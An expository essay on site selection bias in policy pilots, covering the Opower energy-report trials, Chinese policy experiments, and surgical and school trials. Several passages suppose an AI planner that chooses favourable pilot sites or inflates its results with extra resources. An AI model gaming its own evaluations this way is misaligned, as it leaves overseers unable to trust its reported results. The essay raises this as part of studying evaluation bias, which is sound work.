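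If the whole country saved at the rate of the least responsive site, households would spend $695 million less on electricity in the first year, compared with $3.62 billion less at the rate of the most responsive site. Over two years, saving a kilowatt-hour cost 0.88 cents at the cheapest site and 14 times that at the most expensive. Allcott cites estimates of 1.6 to 5 cents for other conservation programmes. A utility that relied on results from the wrong site could therefore buy a poor programme or turn down a good one. One early partner dropped the letters because they cost too much for what they saved.

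Allcott had made this kind of projection himself in a 2010 article in *Science*, where he and Sendhil Mullainathan used a single trial in Minnesota to argue that a national programme would save billions of dollars. In their 2011 paper, *External Validity and Partner Selection Bias*, they returned to the question with 14 trials and found that their national estimate would have differed by billions of dollars if they had happened to evaluate another trial first.

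### Predicting the later sites

Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. They began with personal contacts, then cold-called other utilities that seemed likely to be interested, and went ahead with any that agreed. Each utility then decided, with Opower's advice, which of its customers would take part. Opower had an incentive to get good early results, because they influenced whether other utilities would buy the programme. Allcott points out that charities and social programmes have a similar incentive when their funding depends on early evaluations. An AI planner would also have this incentive if its policy went ahead only after a successful pilot.

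Ten trials with 508,295 households, spread over several regions, look like a good basis for a forecast. Allcott also had data on twelve traits of the households or their neighbourhoods, including income, education, age of the house and type of heating. Four clearly predicted larger savings: using more electricity than the neighbours, having electric heating, having a pool and living in a larger home. A household that used 10 percentage points more than its average neighbour saved about 0.27 percentage points more.

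He adjusted for these traits in two ways. The first, linear prediction, starts from the average saving in the first ten sites and adds a correction for each trait:

*predicted saving = saving in first ten sites + sum over traits of (extra saving per unit of the trait × difference in the trait's average between later and first sites)*

Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others and were more common at the later sites, which raised the prediction by about 0.24 points. The second method, re-weighting, gives some households in the first ten sites more weight than others so that the averages of the four traits match those of the later sites. It keeps the weights as equal as that condition allows.

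Some sites mailed the letter more often than others, so Allcott also adjusted every figure to the same frequency.

| | Average saving in the first year |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by re-weighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by linear prediction | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. American households spent $138 billion a year on electricity, so errors of this size would overstate the first-year savings of a national programme by $560 million and $920 million. Allcott estimates that gaps this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times if the predictions were sound.

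A weak link between joining early and responding strongly was enough to make the forecast badly wrong. For a gap of this size, with ten sites chosen out of 111, the earlier formula gives a correlation between selection and site effect of 0.25 to 0.3. Most of the variation in site effects was therefore unrelated to which sites came first.

### Why adjusting for household traits did not help

An evaluator who assumed that the later sites would match the first ten would have done as well as one who used re-weighting, and better than one who used linear prediction. Allcott also predicted the saving at each of the 101 later sites and found no correlation between the predictions and the actual savings. At 77 of those sites, the prediction differed from the measured effect by more than chance would readily explain.

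One reason is that household data contain little information about the utility. Comparing customers of the same utility cannot show whether people respond differently to a for-profit company and a cooperative, because they all have the same supplier. Comparing the first ten sites is not much better, because they were few and covered a narrow range. When Allcott scored utilities on traits such as ownership, size and local income, 61 of the 101 later sites fell outside the first ten's range of scores. His predictions were less accurate for those 61.

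A trait can even have opposite effects within a site and between sites. Across the country, utilities in areas that voted Democratic tended to get larger savings, but within the first ten sites, Democratic neighbourhoods often saved less. Allcott explains that within a city these neighbourhoods are poorer, have more flats and rented homes, and use less electricity, whereas Democratic counties are on average richer and better educated. An evaluator who used the neighbourhood pattern to predict differences between utilities would have adjusted in the wrong direction, so Allcott left the trait out of his household predictions.

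Adjusting for household traits predicted effects less accurately than a plain average, even with detailed records. For the later sites, Allcott knew only the averages of the traits, but for the first ten he had full records for every household. He tested the methods on those ten, predicting each site's effect from the other nine. The plain average of the other nine missed the true effect by 0.33 points on average. Linear prediction missed by 0.46 points, and a more flexible version by 0.43. A different weighting method missed by 1.28 points, because in two of the sites it gave a handful of unusual households very large weights.

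A check that Hotz and colleagues had proposed did not reveal the failure either. It uses data from the trial sites to predict how people in a new site behave *without* the policy, since a bad prediction would suggest that the sites differ. In the Opower data, these predictions were off by about 3 per cent of electricity use, but the size of the error was unrelated to the error in predicting the letter's effect. Allcott explains that electricity use depends mostly on the weather, while the response to the letter varies for many other reasons.

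The approximation by Andrews and Oster would not have helped either. It applies when sites decide whether to join by forecasting the effect, in which case unrecorded traits shift the estimate in the same direction as recorded ones. Here the recorded traits suggested that the later sites would do at least as well as the first ten, but the later sites did worse, so scaling up the linear correction would have increased the error. Most of the utilities were not acting on a forecast, so this case does not refute the approximation, but an evaluator looking only at the first ten sites could not have known that.

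### Why the first sites did better

Sites that started later saved less, by an average of 0.173 percentage points for each year. Each of the first eleven sites saved at least 1.34 per cent, while the 46 sites that started after January 2012 averaged 1.05 per cent.

The estimated speed of the decline depends on the statistical method. The figure of 0.173 comes from a method that gives more weight to sites with more precise results. In an appendix, Allcott weights the sites more evenly and finds a decline of only 0.037 points a year. He describes the two sets of results as very similar, but the plain averages fit the larger figure much better. If the last 46 sites averaged 1.05 per cent and all 111 averaged 1.31, the first 65 must have averaged about 1.49. At 0.037 points a year, that drop of 0.44 points would take twelve years, but the programme had been running for five.

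The letters do not seem to have become worse. Utilities did not mail them significantly less often over time, and Opower's managers thought small changes had improved them. The decline stayed the same when Allcott allowed for changes in local wages and electricity use, so it probably was not caused by the recession of those years, which could have left people with less electricity use to cut. A change in who received the letters is the more likely explanation.

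Part of that change was deliberate. Utilities knew that heavy users had more to save, so they often began with them and added lighter users if the programme went well. Each new site within a utility saved on average 0.091 points less than the one before. The drop was only 0.059 points when Allcott compared sites with the same average electricity use, which suggests that starting with heavy users explains about a third of it. With the more even weighting, starting with heavy users explains nearly all of the drop.

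But expansion within utilities accounts for little of the overall trend. After Allcott allowed for the order in which each utility added its sites, the decline by start date was still 0.174 points a year. Most of this decline came from differences between the utilities that joined early and those that joined late, and he found little sign that anyone had chosen the early utilities because the programme would work best there. Opower's president told him that neither the company nor the utilities knew at first whether the programme would work on a large scale, let alone where it would work best. The president had an interest in the company, but this recollection fits the haphazard way in which Opower found its first partners.

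Two traits of the utilities appear to have affected both when they joined and how much their customers saved. One was how wealthy and environmentally minded the local population was, which Allcott measured with an index of seven items, including income, hybrid car ownership and Green Party votes. Utilities that scored highly were more likely to join early, and their customers saved more. States with greener voters are more likely to require utilities to run conservation programmes, and greener customers are probably more willing to act on the advice.

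The other trait was ownership. For-profit utilities usually have little reason to help customers buy less electricity, and most waited until others had shown that the letters worked or until regulators tightened the rules. Cooperatives and other non-profit utilities were much more likely to be among the first. Savings at for-profit utilities were about 0.49 points lower than at non-profit ones with the same other recorded traits. Allcott suggests that customers of for-profit utilities may pay less attention to what their utility sends them. He cites surveys in which these customers report lower satisfaction, but he could not test the explanation directly.

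These mechanisms outweighed another that should have made the programme look more effective at later sites. As the programme spread, it reached regions where people use more electricity, and heavy users tend to respond more. Among the utilities' first sites, electricity use was about 5 kilowatt-hours a day higher for each year later that a site started.

An evaluator could have asked the utilities how they picked customers and learned that they chose heavy users. The evaluator would not have discovered the effect of ownership this way, because nobody had chosen cooperatives for their responsive customers. An evaluator who asked an AI planner how it picked trial sites might learn that it had deliberately chosen favourable ones.

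When Allcott controlled for all the recorded traits of the utilities and sites, the decline shrank from 0.175 to 0.122 points a year, so those traits explain just under a third of it. Factors he could not observe account for the rest.

### From 111 sites to the whole country

The 58 utilities were a selected group out of 882 that could have joined. Their customers were richer and greener than average, which makes the letters look more effective than they would be nationally. But ownership, which had made the first ten sites look too good, made the 58 utilities look slightly worse than the country as a whole. By then, 74 per cent of Opower's partners were for-profit, compared with 15 per cent of the utilities that had not joined.

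The national forecast fell each time Allcott added information. In a 2014 draft he calculated that the first ten sites implied savings of about $2.3 billion in the first year. The average of all 111 sites implies $1.80 billion, and adjusting that average for the traits of the other utilities lowers the forecast to $1.45 billion. Even that may be too high, because the adjustment misses any traits he could not observe that also influenced which of the 882 utilities joined.

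To see how much a lottery would have helped, Allcott treated the 111 sites as the whole target population. For each possible number of sites, he drew 1,000 random sets and compared their averages with the true mean of 1.31 per cent. He then added sites in the order they had joined and made the same comparison. The random sets were much more accurate when the number of sites was small. The actual order did not approach the same accuracy until all but the last 10 to 30 sites were included.

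The spread of site effects gives a rough idea of the difference:

| Sites used | Error with sites in the order they joined | Typical error with sites drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 points | 0.13 points |
| 65 | 0.18 points | 0.04 points |

Two sites drawn at random would usually have come closer to the truth than the first ten did, and about six would have been as accurate as the first 65. The error shrinks as more utilities join, but more slowly than the error of a random sample. With the first ten sites, the error was nearly three times that of a random sample of the same size, and with the first 65 it was about five times.

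Sorting the sites into two groups by the index of wealth and environmental outlook, and drawing half the sample from each, reduced the error by only about 6.5 per cent, and only for samples of fewer than 14 sites. Adjusting the forecast for the traits of utilities worked better, but only with about 25 sites or more. It then clearly improved on the plain average of the early sites, though random selection was still more accurate. With fewer than 25 sites, and most pilots have far fewer, the adjusted forecast was unreliable and could change a lot when another site joined.

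### Six possible remedies

Allcott considers six ways to deal with site selection bias. The first, statistical adjustment, had failed with ten sites. The second is to replace randomised trials with cheaper studies that more sites might accept. For example, a utility could mail the letter to everyone and compare electricity use before and after. This would widen the choice of sites but make each site's result less reliable.

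He could measure this loss at the first ten sites because the randomised trials there had given the right answer, a saving of 1.67 per cent. A before-and-after comparison that allowed for the weather gave 2.92 per cent, and using other utilities in the same state as a benchmark gave 2.88. These errors of about 1.2 points are two to three times the size of the site selection bias. At individual sites these methods missed by about 1.8 points on average, so a utility would have got a better forecast from trials in other places than from a non-randomised study of its own customers. When a policy changes the outcome by only 1 or 2 per cent, a small change from some other cause can be larger than the effect itself. This would be less of a problem for a policy with a large effect.

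The third remedy is to state which sites the policy is meant for and compare them with the pilot sites on known traits. This comparison can alert an evaluator to a problem but does not correct it. It also requires data on sites that have not taken part. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) describes such data as rarely available in enough detail when a trial is being planned. American utilities are unusual in having such data, because they report their sales, ownership and conservation spending to the federal government.

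A fourth option is to repeat the trial in sites chosen to differ on traits that might matter. Opower's first ten sites already differed on several such traits, and the forecast still failed. Bouyamourn has since proposed a more systematic method in which researchers name specific threats to external validity in advance, then choose the sites that best protect against them in the worst case. He also encourages funders to state such threats in advance and commit to designs that guard against them. But the method requires knowing which traits predict the effect, and before the Opower trials few people would have known that ownership was one of them. An AI planner may be better suited to the method than a human team if it can examine more traits, but it would also be naming the threats to its own result.

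Fifth, Allcott suggests working harder to recruit reluctant sites. This can help even if nobody knows why they differ, just as following up with people who don't answer a survey makes it more representative. For Opower, it would have meant persuading for-profit utilities to join at the start, when they had little reason to.

The last remedy is to run the trial everywhere or in sites drawn at random, preferably after sorting them into groups by relevant traits. Recruiting reluctant sites may reduce the bias from unrecorded traits, but this remedy removes it if the chosen sites take part. Allcott accepts that it costs more and will not always be worth the money. It may not have been worth the money for the Opower reports, which are cheap letters that a utility can cancel at any time.

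### Later trials of the same letter

Jachimowicz, Hauser and colleagues (2018), in *The Critical Role of Second-Order Normative Beliefs in Predicting Energy Conservation*, later analysed 211 trials with 16.2 million households in 27 states. Savings averaged 1.59 per cent across states, with state averages ranging from 0.81 to 2.55 per cent. Trials that started later again showed smaller savings, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the study measured savings over the whole life of each trial. Savings tend to grow as households keep receiving letters, so later trials had less time to reach a high average. For the same reason, the 1.59 per cent average does not show that the letters had become more effective than in Allcott's data, which covered only the first year.

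Jachimowicz and colleagues also surveyed about 2,000 people in the same states, asking whether they, and most of their neighbours, believed that saving energy helps the environment. Savings were larger in states where people thought their neighbours believed this, but people's own beliefs did not predict savings. Allcott's records had no measure of beliefs about neighbours, and a utility is unlikely to have had one when it decided whether to join. These beliefs alone explained only about 3 per cent of the variation between trials, so they cannot account for much of what Allcott left unexplained.

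The letter's effect changed more when it was moved to another country than it usually did between American utilities. *Social Norms and Energy Conservation Beyond the US* (Andor, Gerster and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of a similar letter with 11,630 households in Kassel, Germany, which found a saving of 0.7 per cent. These households used only about 2,300 kilowatt-hours a year, so the letter saved each of them roughly 16 kilowatt-hours, compared with an average of about 170 in the American trials. The German letter differed from the American one, partly because German utilities read meters only once a year and could not update the comparison in every letter.

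In this case a known trait did indicate whether the effect would be larger or smaller. Andor and colleagues found that heavy users responded more strongly, with the top tenth saving 3.1 per cent, so anyone who knew how little electricity Germans use could have expected a smaller effect. The team calculates that the average German saving would have to reach 6.3 per cent for the letter to cut carbon emissions as cheaply as in the United States.

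National projections still tend to rely on the assumption that Allcott tested. J-PAL's *Reducing energy and water use through information and social comparisons*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, estimates that letters to every American household would deliver 0.8 to 1.3 per cent of the emissions cuts that the country pledged in Paris. It says this holds only if the effects last and are "the same at scale". There is some evidence that they last, since savings at three utilities faded by only 10 to 20 per cent a year after the letters stopped. But the data from the 111 sites is evidence that the effects are not the same at scale.

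None of these later studies drew its utilities at random, and new trials still run where a utility is willing. Oracle, the software company that bought Opower, still sells the programme. In *Timing is Everything*, Fredman and Tight, who work for Oracle, describe a randomised trial in spring 2025 of a new version that compares neighbours' electricity use at peak hours. It covered 313,417 customers, more than three times as many as the largest of the first ten trials, but one city-owned utility in California served all of them. A for-profit utility in another state would learn little from the trial about how its own customers would respond.

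## Policy pilots in China: officials who gain when a trial succeeds

Opower's first partners had little idea where the energy reports would work best, yet the early results still overstated how well the programme worked. Chinese officials who host a policy pilot have more at stake, because those whose pilots lead to national policies are more likely to be promoted. Most pilots in China run in places richer than the rest, and the central government does not seem to fully account for this when it interprets the results.

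In their 2021 draft of *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang traced 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020. The 2025 version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, keeps the main findings on site choice, extra effort during pilots and how the central government interprets the results. Its abstract reports favourable sites in "most" experiments, while the draft put the share at more than 80 per cent. The detailed figures below come from the draft.

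### From point to surface

The Chinese government calls a pilot site an "experimentation point" (*shidian*). A central ministry publishes guidelines for the policy, and each participating local government responds with its own plan. The trial may then spread to more places in several waves. If the central government judges it a success, it promotes some of the sites as models and extends the policy nationwide, a process called "from point to surface". Unsuccessful trials usually stop spreading, and the government seldom cancels one openly.

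The Communist Party introduced land reform region by region in the 1940s because it could not carry out the reform everywhere at once. In the 1980s and 1990s, Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun made local trials a principle of economic reform.

A pilot can run in whole provinces, in the cities within them, or in the counties below those cities. The central government usually assigns the sites but sometimes invites volunteers. Often it picks only the provinces, and each provincial government then chooses the cities or counties.

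The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates national policy, has a rule that pilot sites "should be fairly representative", because pilots exist to gather knowledge for national reform rather than to solve one place's problems.

### Richer sites in four experiments out of five

To check whether ministries followed the rule, Wang and Yang searched a legal database hosted by Peking University for documents that mention experimentation points or experimental zones. They found 19,812 documents, about three-quarters of them from local governments, and sorted them into the 633 experiments. Of these experiments, 594 tested policies for possible national use. By the end of the period, 494 of those had finished, and 54.5 per cent of the finished ones had become national policies.

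For each experiment, they compared GDP per person in the year before the pilot between the pilot sites and the places that did not take part. They divided the difference by its standard error to get a t-statistic, which measures how hard the difference is to explain by chance. When a pilot ran in cities or counties, they compared places only within the same province. A ministry that picked rich provinces and then typical counties inside them would pass this test, so it probably understates how far the sites differ from the whole country.

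In 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the pilot sites were richer than the rest, compared with about half if the sites had been chosen by lottery. The difference was significant at the 10 per cent level in 50.5 per cent of the experiments, compared with 10 per cent under a lottery. The pattern also held for population and local government revenue, and it remained when Wang and Yang left out the largest municipalities, such as Beijing and Shanghai. It has weakened somewhat over the years, which they think may mean that the central government is learning.

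The carbon trading pilot, for example, began in 2011 in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chongqing, Guangdong and Hubei, all of which Wang and Yang count among the most developed parts of the country. Ten years later the policy went national without a second wave of pilots.

But a rich site makes a policy look better only if the policy works better in rich places. The t-statistics measure only the difference in wealth. A policy that needs skilled administrators may well do better in a rich city, but a subsidy for poor farmers could do more in a poor county. In that case, a pilot in rich counties would make the subsidy look worse than it is.

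Wang and Yang examined this link in detail for one reform, which gave counties more control over their money by letting them deal directly with their province instead of going through a city. The first counties to try it were much richer than the others (t-statistic of about 9), but by 2007 the new sites were poorer than the rest (t-statistic of about −6). Richer counties gained from the reform, while poorer ones did worse afterwards, including those that had joined early. If the whole country had adopted it, the gains and losses would have cancelled out.

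An evaluator who saw only the first waves would have thought the reform a success. The government continued the trial for more than a decade, in 1,246 counties, and never made the reform national. The later waves were informative because they included places where the reform did harm. Other studies of the reform find different effects on growth, depending heavily on the years they cover.

### Were there good reasons to choose rich places?

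Wang and Yang found that the bias in choosing pilot sites was larger, on average, for policies without a timetable for national use published before the pilot began. They counted policies with a timetable as fairly certain to be adopted. If the government had already decided to adopt a policy, it might use a pilot to settle the details and care little about where it ran. If that explained the bias, sites should have been least representative for the policies with a timetable.

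| National policies tested | Experiments | Average number of sites | Average t-statistic | Sites clearly unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable announced first | 190 | 22.7 | 2.12 | 53% |
| No timetable | 404 | 18.3 | 2.95 | 51% |
| Central government assigned the sites | 324 | 11.8 | 2.53 | 39% |
| Places could volunteer | 270 | 30.6 | 3.01 | 64% |

The share of experiments with clearly unrepresentative sites was about the same with and without a timetable, so the higher average for uncertain policies probably comes from a minority of pilots in especially rich places. Even so, the government was no more careful in choosing sites for uncertain policies, where it had the most to learn.

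Another possible reason to choose richer places is that they tend to have more capable administrations, which might give a complicated policy a fairer test. Wang and Yang reject this explanation because, they say, sites were slightly less representative when one ministry ran the experiment than when several had to cooperate. But their table shows that sites were less representative when several ministries cooperated, with an average t-statistic of 2.84, compared with 2.65 for one ministry. The difference is small and does not rule out administrative capacity as a reason.

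They also simulated how an ideal experimenter would choose sites, using a model by Banerjee and colleagues. This experimenter weighs her own beliefs about the policy against the need to convince sceptics. If she cares only about her own beliefs, she has no need to randomise and may prefer particular sites. For each of three real experiments, they drew 1,000 random sets of counties and found the best set under each of many different beliefs. Fewer than 5 per cent of the best sets had a t-statistic above 1, and none had one above 2.6. One of the real experiments, on tax codes for goods and services, had a t-statistic of 8.5.

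Wang and Yang conclude that good experimental design cannot explain the choice of rich sites. The simulation supports this only weakly, because the computer could choose only among random draws. Out of 1,000 random sets, a handful at most would have a t-statistic above 2.6, and almost none would come near 8.5, so the simulation could not have selected sites as rich as the real ones even if those had been the best choice. A version that left out counties the policy would harm raised the average t-statistic for the tax experiment only to 0.86, but it also drew its sites at random.

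Officials may also run pilots for reasons other than learning. Zhu and Wang, in *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public*, argue that decision-makers can use pilots to build public agreement on controversial policies. A government with that aim has reason to choose sites where the pilot is likely to go well. This would explain the choice of sites without making the results a better forecast for the rest of the country.

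### What officials gain

Local leaders who took part in a pilot that led to a national policy had a 22 per cent higher chance of promotion. An appendix gives a slightly larger difference of 9 to 10 percentage points, against an average promotion rate of 37 per cent. Across all pilots, successful or not, participating leaders had no such advantage. The link need not be causal, since a capable official may run good pilots and earn promotion for other reasons. But officials who believe that a successful pilot improves their chances of promotion have a reason to seek a pilot and make it succeed.

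Wang and Yang tested whether ambition affects which cities take part by estimating each city leader's chance of promotion from age and rank at the start of the term. Leaders must retire at an age that depends on their rank, so an older leader may have no time left to be promoted. A city took part in more pilots when its leader had better prospects. A rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of promotion was associated with about 0.14 more pilots a year, compared with an average of about one. The estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, but the previous leader's prospects had no similar effect, which makes it less likely that something else about the city explains the pattern.

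Almost all of the increase came from ministries whose local offices answered to the local government. Other ministries ran their local offices directly, so a city leader had little control over their pilots and earned less credit for them. Part of the contrast may reflect those ministries having fewer pilots. Still, the contrast fits the idea that officials seek pilots when they can influence the result and benefit from it.

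Wang and Yang also studied personal connections, counting a province as connected to a ministry if the minister had once worked full-time in that province. When a new minister created such a connection, the province received 28.8 per cent more experiments from that ministry. This estimate is also significant only at the 10 per cent level, and figures in an appendix imply an increase of about 21 per cent instead.

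Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the preference for rich places to these political factors. When they accounted for these factors, the link between a city's wealth and its chance of hosting a pilot shrank by 42 or 57 per cent, depending on the method. But richer places also tend to have leaders with better prospects, so the effect of ambition is hard to separate from that of wealth.

### Letting someone else choose

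One possible remedy is to take the choice of sites away from the people who gain from a good result. The Chinese records seem to support this, since 39 per cent of experiments with assigned sites were clearly unrepresentative, compared with 64 per cent of those that allowed sites to volunteer.

Much of this difference could come from the number of sites. Experiments with volunteers had on average 2.6 times as many sites as those with assigned sites, and a larger sample makes the same gap in wealth easier to detect. If the gap were equally large in both groups, the average t-statistic would be roughly 1.6 times as high for volunteers, because it grows with the square root of the number of sites. It was only 1.2 times as high, so the gap may have been no smaller at assigned sites. This calculation is rough, because a few experiments with hundreds of sites raise the averages, but it weakens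 the evidence that assignment produced more representative sites.

Patronage also worked through assignment. Provinces connected to the minister gained experiments mainly when the ministry assigned the sites, and showed no clear gain when places volunteered. Cities whose leaders had better career prospects gained about as many extra pilots through assignment as through volunteering, so assignment did not shut out ambitious local leaders.

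If a ministry chose the pilot sites instead of an AI planner, the planner could not pick places that flatter its own policy. But the ministry might have its own reasons for favoring certain places, and it might want the policy to succeed as much as the planner does. Choosing sites by lottery avoids both problems, provided that nobody can redraw it or overrule the result.

Central control may also have drawbacks unrelated to biased results. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies millions of Chinese policy documents from 2004 to 2020 and finds that a turn towards central control after 2013 led local governments to adapt policies less to local conditions, often at a real economic cost. A lottery that decides only where a pilot runs would leave local officials free to adapt the policy.

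### Extra effort during the pilot

Officials can also improve a pilot's results after the sites are chosen. Wang and Yang compared county spending in each pilot's policy area, such as farming or infrastructure, with spending in other areas and other counties. Each additional pilot raised spending in its policy area by about 5 per cent, and by more where the local leader had better prospects of promotion. When a policy went national, counties that had not hosted the pilot showed no clear increase in that spending.

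A pilot raised the share of spending that went to its area only slightly, by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points from an average of 17.4 per cent. At national roll-out the estimated rise was about 0.1 points, but with the fullest set of controls the margin of error includes a rise as large as the one during pilots. The spending records also stop in 2006, before the years with the most experiments. The evidence that the extra money disappeared is therefore suggestive, though it fits local leaders' incentives, since they gain less from a policy's success once every county has it.

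Choosing sites by lottery would not remove this kind of error. In the earlier example of four towns, suppose that extra effort by any town hosting the pilot adds 1 point to the effect. The average effect measured in pilots in randomly chosen towns would then be 3 points, although the scheme would achieve only 2 in normal use. An AI planner that controlled money or staff could inflate its results in the same way, even if it could not choose the sites.

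### Does the central government see through it?

Rich sites and extra effort would do less harm if the central government discounted trial results to account for them. To test whether it does, Wang and Yang looked for events that improved conditions at a pilot site but were unrelated to the policy.

Chinese counties earn large sums by converting farmland to other uses. These earnings depend partly on the terrain and on national interest rates, and Wang and Yang used both to isolate the part of a county's land revenue that came from luck. A lucky county has more to spend, so its pilot may go well, but that success is no evidence that the policy would work elsewhere. A central government that allowed for luck would be no more likely to adopt a policy because its pilot counties had been lucky.

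The study found that a policy was more likely to become national if a windfall raised a pilot county's land revenue. The reported increase is 2.9 percentage points when revenue doubled, but this treats a doubling as one unit on a logarithmic scale. If the scale is the natural logarithm, as is usual in economics, a doubling is about 0.7 units and the increase would be nearer 2 points.

The result is probably also less certain than it looks. The test uses 18,464 observations of pilot counties, but all the counties that tried a policy share one outcome, since the policy either became national or did not. Wang and Yang allowed for similarities among counties in the same province, but not for the outcome shared by counties in different provinces that tried the same policy.

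Another test used cities that got a new party secretary after a pilot had begun, so the newcomer's ambition could not have influenced whether the city joined. When the new secretary's promotion prospects were one standard deviation (a typical difference between leaders) better than the old one's, the policy's chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points. Changes of leader before the pilot had no clear effect.

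Wang and Yang also found that policies with clearly unrepresentative pilot sites were 21 to 23 percentage points more likely to become national. The difference was 27 points for policies without a timetable. Flattering results could explain this, but ministries may also have chosen rich places for policies they already favoured. The tests based on windfalls and new leaders are more convincing, because neither event played a part in choosing the sites.

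Together, these results suggest that the central government gives the policy some of the credit for a site's good fortune. They do not show that it ignores the site's circumstances altogether, because an evaluator who discounted most but not all of a windfall would also adopt slightly more policies when pilot counties were lucky.

### Who gains after roll-out

Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth fell by 74 per cent when it went from the pilot sites to the rest of the country. The drop from Opower's first ten sites to its later ones was much smaller, at about a quarter.

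Site selection bias can explain only part of the 74 per cent drop. Extra effort during the pilots would also produce a drop. So would chance, because the comparison covers only policies that the government adopted, and it was more likely to adopt those whose pilots happened to turn out well. Their effects would tend to shrink later even if the sites had been representative. When Wang and Yang took account of site choice and career incentives, the drop rose to 85 per cent. This is puzzling, because if those two factors caused much of the drop, accounting for them should have made it smaller.

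The benefits were also uneven. Among counties that had not hosted a pilot, those most like the pilot sites in income and public finances grew faster after the policy became national. For each standard deviation of difference from the pilot sites, annual growth in GDP per person was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points lower, against an average of about 8 per cent. Most pilot sites were rich, so national policies tended to favour richer counties, which Wang and Yang warn could widen the gap between regions.

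They report a similar but much smaller advantage for counties whose leaders had career prospects like those of leaders at the pilot sites. This advantage vanished when they controlled for the county, the year and the policy together.

### Trials that never reached the central government

The records include only experiments that the central government had endorsed, so they omit any trial that a county ran on its own and no ministry took up. The sites of those local trials may differ from the ones in the data. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* finds that the first places to adopt reforms from below were typically politically peripheral counties, where limited central oversight left more room to take risks. Including such trials might weaken the tendency toward rich sites, though peripheral counties are not necessarily poor.

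Volunteer sites may also have become harder to distinguish from assigned ones. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* describes forced experimentation under Xi Jinping. If superiors expect local governments to experiment, a city recorded as a volunteer may have had little choice.

Wang and Yang also do not estimate how China would have fared without trials. The government dropped about 225 of the 494 national policies whose trials had finished, even though most trials took place in richer sites. Without trials, it might have adopted some of those policies nationwide.

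## Surgery, schools and microcredit: the bias can run either way

The choice of trial sites can make a policy look better or worse than it is. The first Opower sites made the energy reports look better than they proved to be elsewhere, and China's richer pilot sites probably did the same for many policies. Trials of an operation on the neck arteries also made it look better, because they took place in unusually safe hospitals. But the American school districts that take part in education studies would have made a federal reading programme look worse than it was. Lenders that join microcredit trials differ from other lenders in many ways, yet the effects of microcredit have varied only moderately from trial to trial.

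### Surgery: only the safest hospitals could join

In the 1990s, two large trials tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a hardened artery in the neck to prevent strokes. According to Allcott, hospitals and surgeons could take part only if they had experience with the operation and low past death rates. This rule protected patients, but it also selected sites by part of the effect being measured, because the operation's overall benefit depends on both the strokes it prevents and the deaths it causes. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use then nearly doubled.

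Wennberg and colleagues (1998) checked how patients fared in ordinary practice. They studied 113,300 patients insured by Medicare, the American public scheme that mainly covers people over 65. At hospitals that had not taken part in the trials and did few of these operations, 2.5 per cent of patients died around the time of surgery. The risk was lower at the trial hospitals, after adjustment for other factors:

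| Compared with hospitals outside the trials that did | Risk of death at trial hospitals | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Many of these operations | 15% lower | 0 to 31% |
| An average number | 25% lower | 7 to 40% |
| Few | 43% lower | 25 to 56% |

If these ratios also held for the unadjusted rates, about 1.4 per cent of patients died at the trial hospitals, compared with 1.7 per cent at the busy hospitals outside the trials and 1.9 per cent at those that did an average number of operations.

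A difference of about one percentage point in surgical death rates can decide whether the operation is worth having. Suppose it spares 20 in every 1,000 patients a fatal stroke over the following years. It would then save a net six lives per 1,000 patients at a trial hospital, where 14 die from surgery, but cause a net five deaths at a hospital that seldom performs it, where 25 die. Patients also differ in how much they stand to gain, and Allcott reports that drugs might have been the better choice for some classes of patients and hospitals.

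An evaluator could have foreseen this bias, because the trials' explicit entry rule clearly favoured the operation. Most of the difference between the trial hospitals and the least practised ones was also associated with the number of operations, which is easy to record. The busiest hospitals outside the trials may have been nearly as safe as those inside. A health authority could therefore have limited the operation to hospitals that met the trials' entry standard, where the trials' results would have been a better guide to what patients could expect.

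Drawing hospitals by lot would not have removed all of the error. Wennberg and colleagues found that even at the trial hospitals, Medicare patients died substantially more often than the trials had reported. The choice of hospitals cannot explain a difference within the same hospitals. The trials may have enrolled healthier patients than those who later had the operation, or used only some of each hospital's surgeons.

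### Better hospitals can also make a treatment look worse

The entry rule for these trials was strict, but hospitals that host trials are unusual in general. Allcott compared 4,653 American hospitals, of which 1,722 had hosted a trial of a drug or similar treatment and 1,265 a trial of a procedure such as surgery or radiation. The trial hospitals were larger, did more surgery and were in richer, better-educated counties. On average, they had five or six more of the 21 advanced technologies on a standard list, and they followed recommended surgical practice more closely. A smaller share of their patients died after heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia.

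But patients rated these hospitals' doctors and nurses lower for communication, and the hospitals had higher rates of surgical complications and of conditions that patients acquired during their stay. Allcott cautions that this may reflect sicker patients rather than worse care.

A difficult operation will probably look better in such hospitals, because the surgeon's skill is part of the treatment. Allcott cites evidence that surgery is more effective in areas that perform more of it. But for other treatments, good care may leave less to improve. A drug that prevents a quarter of deaths from some illness would save three patients per 100 in a hospital where 12 would otherwise die, but only two in a better hospital where eight would. A trial in the better hospital would understate what the drug could do elsewhere.

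So a good site can raise the result if its strengths help to deliver the policy, or lower it if they already provide what the policy is meant to provide.

### Schools: the districts that join studies

The general formula that Olsen and colleagues derived for purposive selection allows for both directions. They treat a deliberately chosen set of sites as if it were a random draw in which some sites had better odds than others, although nobody knows the odds. Written out, the three factors in the formula are:

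*expected bias = correlation of site effect and chance of selection × standard deviation of site effects × (standard deviation of the chances ÷ average chance)*

Standard deviations and average probabilities cannot be negative, so the sign of the correlation determines the direction of the bias. The other two factors determine how large the bias is for a given correlation.

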